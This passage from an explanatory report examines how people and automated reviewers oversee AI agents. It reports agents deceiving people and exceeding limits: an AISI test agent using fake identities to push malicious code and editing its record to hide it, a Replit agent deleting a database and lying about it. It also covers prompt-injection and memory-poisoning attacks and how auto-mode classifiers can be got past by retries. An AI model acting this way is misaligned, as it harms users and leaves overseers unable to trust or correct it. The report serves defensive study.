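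The design also cannot show whether a few testers were consistently careful or all of them were careful some of the time. If some people are reliably careful, a company could look for them and give them the riskiest decisions. If everyone is equally unreliable, a second, independent reviewer would raise the catch rate from 13.6% to about 25%. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, it conceded that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, but the experiment does not show how many people do that.

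### How far to trust the 13.6%

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error from random variation is only about two percentage points either way. The study's set-up is a larger source of doubt about the result.

The 13.6% figure may be too low for real work. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that was not theirs, so they had nothing of their own to lose, and being paid to complete a study may have encouraged them to keep going. Developers working on their own projects have more reason to read a prompt, and they know which files and servers matter. But the figure may also be too high, because the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the command was clearly dangerous. Grigorev's case also shows that people with something to lose are not always cautious. It is hard to say which of these influences is stronger.

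It is also unclear how much the testers knew about the commands. The text of the post calls them "paid professional testers", but the caption of its chart, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, calls them "paid developers". Someone who tests software for a living might not recognise a destructive shell command that an experienced developer would notice, and so might approve it even after reading the prompt carefully.

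Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison, and it published the result to justify a change to that product. Its post describes the method in a single paragraph. The test also favoured the automated reviewer, because the command was clearly dangerous and the reviewer's rules list dangerous kinds of action. These concerns don't make the human result wrong, and small flaws in the design can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but an outside team with no product to sell should repeat the experiment. The day after the post appeared, Willison accepted that asking people to approve every action does not produce safe behaviour, but he wanted independent confirmation of a separate claim that auto mode had stopped every prompt injection in another test.

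The most important missing number is the testers' false alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts they refused, which would help explain why they missed so much. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts in general, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, meaning they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused only 0.5%, d′ would be about 1.5, meaning they had a moderate ability to recognise danger but were very reluctant to refuse anything. Better information might help in the first case, but in the second, people may need a reason to slow down before approving.

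### What approval rates can show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. In March, Anthropic reported a rate of 93%, so the share of prompts that users refuse seems to have fallen from 7% to 3% within a few months.

As with clinicians' override rates, the approval rate alone does not show how well users spot dangerous commands. Suppose users answer 10,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands, and refuse 300. Those refusals could include all 10 dangerous commands or none, and the approval rate would be 97% either way. Even if they included all 10, users would have refused the other 290 for some other reason, perhaps because the command was harmless but pointless.

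Anthropic contrasts the 3% of permission prompts that users refuse with the 39% of Claude's proposed plans that they reject. The higher figure shows that users are willing to say no, but people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described planning as a negotiation, in which they questioned the agent's choice of classes or folders and asked for several revisions. Rejecting a plan is an ordinary part of that process. A permission prompt usually offers much less to disagree with, so even very attentive users would refuse far fewer prompts than plans.

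The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have started to make better requests. The set of prompts that users see has changed as well. By June 2026, half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% of these rules allow any shell command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python that can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

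Users catch none of the dangerous commands that run without a prompt. If prompts were off for a quarter of dangerous commands, and users caught 13.6% of the rest, they would catch about 10% overall.

Some approval prompts do not contain enough information for anyone to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. An attentive user may approve such a request because refusing everything unclear would make the agent useless.

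### When people expect trouble

Two smaller experiments produced much higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Some steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file's name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from raw invoice data.

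The 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt caught 45% of unsafe requests (54 of 120) and refused 8.3% of harmless ones (10 of 120). Another 20, who saw the user's original restriction and a history linked to the request, caught 76% of unsafe requests and refused 14% of harmless ones. In signal detection terms, the second group was better at telling the two kinds of request apart (d′ of about 1.8, compared with 1.3) and also readier to refuse (criterion of about 0.2, compared with 0.75). The catch rate alone therefore overstates how much the extra information helped. The groups were small and the researchers call their analysis exploratory, so the figures could easily change in a larger study.

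*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

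The group that set rules did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who judged every action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Yan's counts imply that the rule-setting group blocked about 40%, which would put the people who judged every action at roughly 60% and the automated reviewer at roughly 54%. People who judged every action did slightly better than the model here, unlike in Anthropic's result, though a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The two results do not contradict each other, because Yan tested a different automated reviewer on everyday tasks, but they show that the 13.6% and 89% figures do not apply to people and machines in general.

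Yan also found that fewer prompts did not necessarily lead to better judgment. Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts, but approved overreach more often than those who judged all 18 actions. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Some approvals may also not have been mistakes, because a user may be happy for an agent to do something extra.

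| Experiment | Reviewers | Harmful share of cases | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% | 8.3% |
| Yan, judging every action | People without software backgrounds | 39% | About 60% | Few |

The volunteers who saw the ordinary prompt caught about three times the share of dangerous actions that Anthropic's testers did, even though the prompt left out much of the evidence they needed. One possible explanation is the low-prevalence effect. The volunteers saw many harmful requests, which gave them reason to look for harm, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what may have been dozens of ordinary ones. The volunteers also had nothing to do but judge requests, while the testers were trying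 to get coding done. The experiments differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

Dangerous actions are probably much rarer in everyday use than in any of these experiments. Perhaps only one prompt in thousands is dangerous, far fewer than even one in 50. If rarity does reduce the catch rate, 13.6% could be too high for everyday use, despite the artificial setting.

### People who check and still miss

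Some people miss a problem even when they are looking for one. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a mistake that the automatic checks detected, and in two it had a mistake that they did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

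Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), which were mistakes that passed the checks. They were usually confident even when they missed a defect. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Nearly everyone had checked something. The researchers followed each task to see where the checking broke down.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
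|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 |
| Participant did more than the required check | 65 |
| Participant tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The test produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. They failed most often when deciding what to test. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

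This weakens a common measure of oversight, whether a person did anything before approving. By that measure, participants reviewed more than 90% of the defective code. Time spent was more informative, since participants spent almost 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and about 6 minutes on tasks where they did not. This difference does not show that taking longer causes people to find mistakes, because finding and fixing a mistake also takes time.

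Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company that chose reviewers because they used agents a lot might not get better ones.

Participants did better after they learned that the agent could fool them. After the first of two rounds of three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. More of their checks were relevant, though they did not check more often. Practice may also have helped. Their average confidence hardly changed, even though many had just learned that code they trusted was wrong.

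The benefit of seeing a failure may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is only a hint, but it would be a serious problem if users who become careful after a failure relax after the agent's next success.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested mistakes in code, which differ from dangerous actions such as deleting a database. Participants could also take their time and run tests, while a user facing a permission prompt often cannot test the command safely. Some participants said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high. The results also depended heavily on the defect: participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another. The 39% figure is therefore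 a poor estimate of how often people catch agents' mistakes in general. The evidence about where checking fails is more useful, especially because developers describe similar habits in their own work.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four kinds of oversight among the 17 developers they interviewed: setting limits before a task, planning with the agent, watching it work (which they rarely did) and reviewing the result. The developers took shortcuts when reviewing results, trusting the agent's plan and treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Relying on tests this way is risky, since the silent defects in the experiment passed every test that the participants were given.

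Developers also skimmed function names or the agent's summary of its changes. When they knew little about a programming language or library, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked legitimate. Another compared the answers of two agents and trusted them more when they agreed. This comparison helps if the agents make different mistakes, but both could misunderstand an unclear request in the same way.

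Many of these shortcuts are reasonable given the amount of work. Each time an agent revises its code, the developer may have to read all of it again, because the agent can change parts that nobody asked it to touch. Some developers read everything when they worked on important systems and checked less when they built prototypes. This saves effort where little can go wrong, as long as the developer judges the stakes correctly.

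Reading the finished code also does not show everything the agent did. An agent can produce correct code after using a credential it had no permission to use, as in the Slack case from OpenAI's system card. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. The others might never learn that an agent had misused a credential unless they saw it happen or a monitor raised an alert.

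### Trained analysts

None of these experiments tested trained security analysts on alerts about agents. The participants were paid testers, volunteers from social media, people without software backgrounds and programmers of mostly intermediate skill. An analyst should recognise more of the dangerous commands than most of these participants and can consult logs before deciding. Finding harm is also the analyst's main job, whereas a developer answers permission prompts while working on another task.

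But analysts usually see few harmful cases, and they often don't know, as the user would, what the agent was supposed to do. Despite their expertise, the radiologists missed 30% of cancers in their normal workload. Analysts may catch more than 13.6% of harmful actions, but it isn't safe to assume that they catch nearly all of them. A company that depends on its analysts would have to measure their catch rate by planting harmful cases among their ordinary alerts.

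## How can an attacker exploit a person's trust in an agent?

In most of those experiments, nobody had designed the requests to win the reviewer's approval, as an attacker would. The easiest way to do that may be to mislead the agent and let it persuade the reviewer. People tend to question a stranger who asks for money or access, but they may trust an agent they chose and perhaps use every day.

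OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes guidance on software security, lists the most critical security risks for AI agents in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The ninth entry, ASI09, covers this kind of attack under the name Human-Agent Trust Exploitation.

### What the category covers

Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the OWASP group behind the list, explains ASI09 on the group's behalf in *Agentic Security*. Attackers use deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations to exploit people's excessive trust in an agent's output and get them to approve something unsafe or fraudulent. In his example, an attacker plants a false entry in an AI assistant's memory, which influences the assistant's check of a payment to a supplier. The assistant reports that the payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A finance employee believes the report and approves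 the fraudulent payment.

The attacker first puts a false claim in something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a stored note. The agent then repeats the claim in its own words, and a person approves an action they would have refused if the attacker had asked directly.

When an agent rewords an email for an employee, it removes clues that people use to spot fraud, such as the sender's address, the tone and the spelling. The employee sees a tidy paragraph from a familiar tool, and the attacker never has to contact the employee directly. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, adds that people who deal with an agent directly become less sceptical and rely more on its answers.

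*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) distinguishes cognitive trust, a judgement that a system is capable and reliable, from affective trust, which comes from warmth and emotional bonds. It cites research in which a human-like voice or face made AI systems seem warmer and more competent. A false report that a check has passed exploits cognitive trust, and in an accounts department this is probably a greater danger than the exploitation of affective trust.

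ASI09 overlaps with other entries on the list. In Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), the attacker manipulates the agent's objectives, choice of tasks or decisions, according to the OWASP definition quoted in Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Sotiropoulos illustrates it with a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In the variant, a user asks for a summary of an email thread, and text hidden in the thread makes the assistant send earlier emails and attachments to an outsider. In Rogue Agents (ASI10), a misaligned or compromised agent acts on its own.

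ASI09 differs from the other categories in that a person authorises the harmful step. An attack can belong to several categories, and the false memory entry in the payment example also counts as memory poisoning (ASI06). The distinction matters mainly for deciding what to fix. If an agent can leak data without asking anyone, a better approval screen won't help, but if the agent has to ask, that screen may be the last defence.

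The person's approval can also confuse an investigation. SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM* notes that the audit record shows the person performing the final action, which can hide the agent's influence. In the payment example, the finance employee would seem to have authorised the fraud unprompted. An organisation therefore needs to record what the agent read and displayed, as well as who approved the action.

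### How much is the agent's word worth?

An agent's reports can be good evidence on ordinary days and worthless during an attack. Suppose that one in 50 requests to change a supplier's bank account is fraudulent. An invoice assistant reports "details checked" for 95% of genuine requests and, through honest mistakes, for 10% of fraudulent ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a request with this report is fraudulent:

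P(fraud | checked) = (0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.2%

The report has reduced the chance of fraud from 2% to about 0.2%, so an employee who relies on it is being reasonable. But suppose an attacker can make the assistant report a check for 95% of fraudulent requests too:

P(fraud | checked) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 2%

The report no longer helps distinguish genuine requests from fraudulent ones, because both receive it equally often. The employee sees the same words in both situations, and long experience with honest reports makes the lower figure seem right.

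For a large payment, the employee does not need to decide which situation applies, because a phone call is worth making either way. Under the earlier rule for when a review is worth its cost, a $10 call that exposes 90% of frauds saves an expected $77 on a $40,000 payment if the chance of fraud is 0.2%, and $720 if it is 2%. On a $1,000 payment, it saves about $2 in the first case and $18 in the second, so it is worth making only in the second. An organisation that trusted its assistant would skip the call on small payments, and an attacker could respond by sending many small invoices.

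### An invoice with a new bank account

The same company's assistant reads invoices and emails, keeps notes on suppliers and prepares payments for an employee to approve. An attacker gets a false account number into the material it reads. The assistant then recommends paying a $40,000 invoice to that account and says that the supplier has changed banks and the details are in order. The supplier, amount and order number are all genuine.

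| Point in the process | Check that could stop the fraud | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Software marks the account number as coming from an outside message | The mark does not appear on the approval screen |
| The assistant tries to save the new account | Only a named employee can change the supplier's record | That employee relies on the assistant's summary |
| The assistant prepares the payment | The payment system compares the account with earlier payments and displays the difference | The assistant can edit the record used for the comparison |
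| The employee reviews the payment | The employee phones the supplier on a number the company already had | The employee uses a number from the email or the assistant |
| The company sends the money | A second person must approve the first payment to a new account | The second person assumes the first one checked |

The phone call is the strongest of these checks because the attacker would also have to control the supplier's phone or have changed the stored number long before. The payment system's comparison is weaker because suppliers sometimes change banks, but it takes almost no effort and can run on every payment. The employee can also use its result to decide when a call is necessary.

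Additional checks help only if they rely on different evidence. If three checks each catch 80% of frauds independently, only 0.8% get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three use the same altered supplier record, they could all miss the same frauds, and 20% would get through, as with a single check.

In Sotiropoulos's version of the attack, the false entry was already in the assistant's memory. It could have been there for weeks, so searching that day's emails might not reveal its origin. OWASP's guide recommends validating what enters an agent's memory and keeping snapshots, so investigators can find a harmful change and undo it.

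### Forms of deception and their defences

A misleading summary makes an action look smaller or safer than it is. To defend against this, the system that will carry out the action should produce the description, including the recipient, the account, the files affected and whether anyone can undo the action. The approval should cover only the action shown on the screen, so that any later change needs new approval.

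Some experimental evidence supports showing people more than the agent's request. Volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues judged requests better when they also saw the user's original restriction and a linked history, but nobody tested that display against an attacker. Few people will read a complete description that lists 4,000 files, so the system has to put unusual items at the top, such as a recipient the company has never used.

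An agent may describe an action accurately but give an invented reason for it, such as that a policy requires the payment or that a manager has already agreed. The reviewer needs to know where each claim came from and be able to open the original. A claim based on the company's own policy document deserves more weight than the same claim in an incoming email. *OWASP ASI09*, by PointGuard AI, which sells security software for agents, recommends recording the source of claims and checking for actions that depart from the agent's plan. Knowing the source does not prove that a claim is true, though. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox can send a false account number from the supplier's genuine address.

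Attackers use false urgency and false authority to try to make the reviewer skip a check. Contacting the supposed manager or supplier directly through a separate channel works well against both. But the organisation has to decide in advance which actions always require this step, whatever the deadline. Otherwise, the reviewer has to judge under pressure whether the emergency is real, and a junior employee may not feel able to delay a request that appears to come from a director. The phone call will sometimes delay the response to a genuine emergency, so the rule should cover only actions where a mistake would do more harm than the delay.

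An attacker can also wear reviewers down with a flood of routine requests, as in Turan's simulation. OWASP's guide calls this threat Overwhelming Human in the Loop, and notes that attackers can also use complex interactions to do it. The guide recommends automating low-risk decisions so that people can focus on high-risk ones. This reduces the number of requests people review, but gives attackers a reason to make harmful actions look low-risk. The risk level should therefore depend on facts that the agent's wording cannot change, such as whether a payment goes to a new account or a command deletes backups.

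An alert can contain an attacker's words, since alerts often quote material the agent wrote or read. A reviewer may then mistake planted text for the monitor's conclusion. The review screen should separate the monitor's findings from quoted material and show quotations as plain text without working links. OWASP's guide similarly advises limiting an agent's ability to print links.

OpenAI's alerts to outside customers give an attacker very little room to exploit a reviewer's trust, because they do not quote the session. The reviewer sees planted text only after opening the logs. If a model summarizes those logs, the planted text may influence the summary too, so the summary needs the same source marks as one written by an agent.

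In the table below, an incident involves real people outside an experiment, an experiment measures people's decisions under controlled conditions, and a hypothesis is a plausible attack without either kind of direct evidence.

| Form | Main defence | Best evidence that it can affect reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summary | Details drawn from the system | Experiment, with requests that left out important history |
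| Invented justification | Marked sources that the reviewer can open | Experiments on other kinds of decision |
| False urgency or authority | Confirmation through a separate channel | Incident, in which the attempt failed |
| Flood of routine requests | Fewer requests, with risk set by fixed facts | Hypothesis, supported by simulation |
| Attacker's text inside an alert | Quoted material kept apart from the monitor's findings | Hypothesis |

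### Has it happened?

When OWASP released the Top 10, it wrote that polished explanations had misled people into approving harmful actions, and it described the risks on the list as real experience. It named examples for several entries, such as an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini, but none for ASI09. OWASP says more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the list, which makes it a good guide to what specialists worry about, though not to how common the attack is.

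PointGuard AI likewise mentions "invoice copilot fraud" among incidents that illustrate ASI09 in production, but it gives no victim, date or loss, so the claim is better treated as a scenario. On this evidence, fraud by an outside attacker through a trusted agent's recommendation is still a hypothesis. It is a credible one, because agents do follow planted text and people do accept wrong advice from machines. Some cases may also be hard to recognise, because the records would show an employee approving a payment in the normal way.

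In the clearest incident, reported by AISI, the agent itself was the deceiver. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to test how well agents could solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

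In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to accept. It created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

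The agent also sent messages and files to other people, trying to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated analysis environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and that the margin between failure and success was narrow.

This was a real attempt to deceive real people, but it doesn't show how they would respond to their own agents. The maintainer was dealing with strangers, and maintainers have good reason to distrust code from strangers. The maintainer might have checked the same code less carefully if their own coding assistant had recommended it. One refusal is also very weak evidence of how often maintainers would refuse.

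The fake identities show a weakness in relying on other people's opinions, because one agent may control several accounts that seem to support a proposal independently. The edited activity is a reason to rely on records that the person or agent making the request cannot change.

The test conditions made this behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. However, agents also misbehaved in runs with adequate instructions. The 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent, so they should not count as 19 separate pieces of evidence.

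AISI is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to the technical report, which Willison quotes. Most of what the public knows comes from AISI, which declined interview requests from Scientific American. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its rules. AISI plans an independent review with METR.

### Can an AI system talk people into things?

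Researchers from AISI, Oxford and other universities have tested AI persuasion on a much larger scale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

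The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved participants' opinions, in points on that scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
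| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for all but the first group. The debaters chose the topics and prepared in advance. Coaching included practice against the AI system that had beaten them, but it did not significantly improve their results.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

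The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better (R² of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit) than the number of accurate claims did (0.75).

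Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation). This suggests that an explanation full of specific but false details could convince someone who approves an agent's actions, and that judging whether the explanation feels honest may offer little protection.

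Approving an agent's action is very different from the decisions participants made in these experiments. Participants had no professional duty to check anything and lost at most £1. The AI systems were instructed to persuade and had several turns to do so, while a permission prompt may contain one sentence. An agent that unknowingly repeats an attacker's claim may not be trying to persuade anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems could influence the people who audit them, but the experiments did not test this. Knowing about the subject may help a little, since the AI systems' lead was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0).

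In a follow-up survey of participants from the first three experiments, conducted a median of 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring about political opinions, but it wouldn't protect the employee in the invoice example, because the attacker needs the employee to believe the claim for only a few minutes.

A label saying that AI wrote the text would probably not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive, and an employee already knows that the invoice assistant is an AI system. The employee would benefit more from knowing that the claim about a new bank account came from an email that arrived that morning.

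### When there is no attacker

Agents can also mislead people without outside influence. As an example of a rogue agent, Sotiropoulos describes one on the coding platform Replit that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. He reports that Replit's chief executive said the agent "hid it and lied about it". Grigorev's agent also described the situation inaccurately, but apparently because it had misunderstood it.

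OWASP's guide is inconsistent about what separates Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors from Human Manipulation, where an attacker uses the agent to influence someone. Its summary table says that Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors arise without direct malicious input, but the longer description says that deceptive behaviour can also occur when attackers use prompt injection. The AISI case is also hard to classify because the agent was an outside attacker from the maintainer's perspective, but it was AISI's own agent and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

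Reviewers often can't tell which kind of deception they face, but some defences work against both. A system-generated list of affected files exposes a false summary whether the agent misunderstood the command, invented the summary or copied it from an attacker. A phone call to the supplier also works in every case. Source marks are less reliable when the agent itself is the problem, because there may be no outside text to mark. A missing source can still be a warning if the software adds the marks and the agent can't write its own.

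Once someone has stopped the action, the response should depend on whether an attacker planted the false claim. If so, the organisation needs to remove the claim from emails, documents and memory, and find every other agent that read it. The attacker may try again with a claim that avoids the check that caught the last one. If nobody planted the claim, removing one document will not help, and investigators should look at the agent's instructions, its permissions and what it does when a task seems impossible. The organisation may need to do both at first, because a log that contains only the agent's final explanation will not show where the false claim began.

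## Can an automated reviewer replace the person?

An automated reviewer can judge an agent's action without reading the agent's account of it, whereas an employee approving a payment can hardly avoid reading that account. Auto mode in Claude Code works this way, and in Anthropic's experiment it blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while paid testers refused 13.6%. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, auto-review, which gives its reviewer more to read.

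### How auto mode decides

Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. It then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, internet requests and the launch of further agents, goes to a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores rules that would allow almost any command, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

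The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's actions (apart from simple lookups) and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. It does not read the agent's own messages or the results that tools return, such as the text of a web page, because planted instructions usually arrive in those results. But if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

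Anthropic tried two other versions. One also read the agent's messages and the tool results, and it did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour. The other read only the agent's actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier's fast filter and slower check read the same material, but the filter outputs yes or no in a single token, while the check reasons step by step. If both flag an action, it does not run. The agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. A separate detector scans incoming text for planted instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

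By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the code repositories linked to it when the session began. Its rules block many actions, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and merging code that no person has approved. The user can lift many of these blocks by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" does not let the agent overwrite a project's shared history unless the user also names the branch. Each permission normally covers one action.

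Some blocks apply whatever the user writes. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own rules of this kind. A limit that the user states only in conversation, such as "don't push", is less secure because the classifier finds it by rereading the conversation, and it can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session.

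Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and resumes once the user approves the action in a prompt. If no user is present, as in a scripted run, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. In March, Claude Code ended such runs instead.

These limits matter because an agent can try again. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and judged each attempt independently, an agent that made three attempts would get at least one through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³), and one that made 20 would almost always succeed. The true figures should be lower, because the classifier will often judge similar commands the same way.

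### Codex's auto-review

Codex runs its agent in a sandbox that restricts which files and networks it can reach. Auto-review examines only requests to cross that boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, so it interrupted the user three times instead of 720.

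The automated reviewer is another Codex agent with a narrower job. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. This access lets it check where a job's name came from, which auto mode's classifier can't do, but also exposes it to the agent's explanations and to any text an attacker has planted. For an agent that reads a lot of outside material, auto mode's approach looks safer.

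| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions beyond reading and editing the project | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| Agent's messages | Hidden from the classifier | Visible, without hidden reasoning |
| Tool results | Hidden from the classifier | Visible |
| Repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
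| User's approval of a blocked action | Can lift many blocks, but not the fixed ones | Allows one retry, which the automated reviewer can refuse again |

### Who gets them by default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode became the default for the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. In late September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise customers, developers with API keys and people who use Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock.

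Within days, Anthropic extended the default to more users, according to its release notes. It reached outside providers on 25 September and every plan on 28 September. The default applies to interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, and users and administrators can still choose another mode. Organisations with settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in Manual mode, as do scripted runs in recent versions.

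On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The test results published with the August change cover only Claude Code, so they give much less reason for confidence in an agent that handles someone's email or calendar, where sending a message may be the harmful act.

OpenAI released auto-review as an option in April. In May, Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026).

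### Misses and false alarms

In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode had a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. The tests included only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also generated 1,000 attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders, and auto mode missed 5.7% of them.

In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording made the classifier worse overall.

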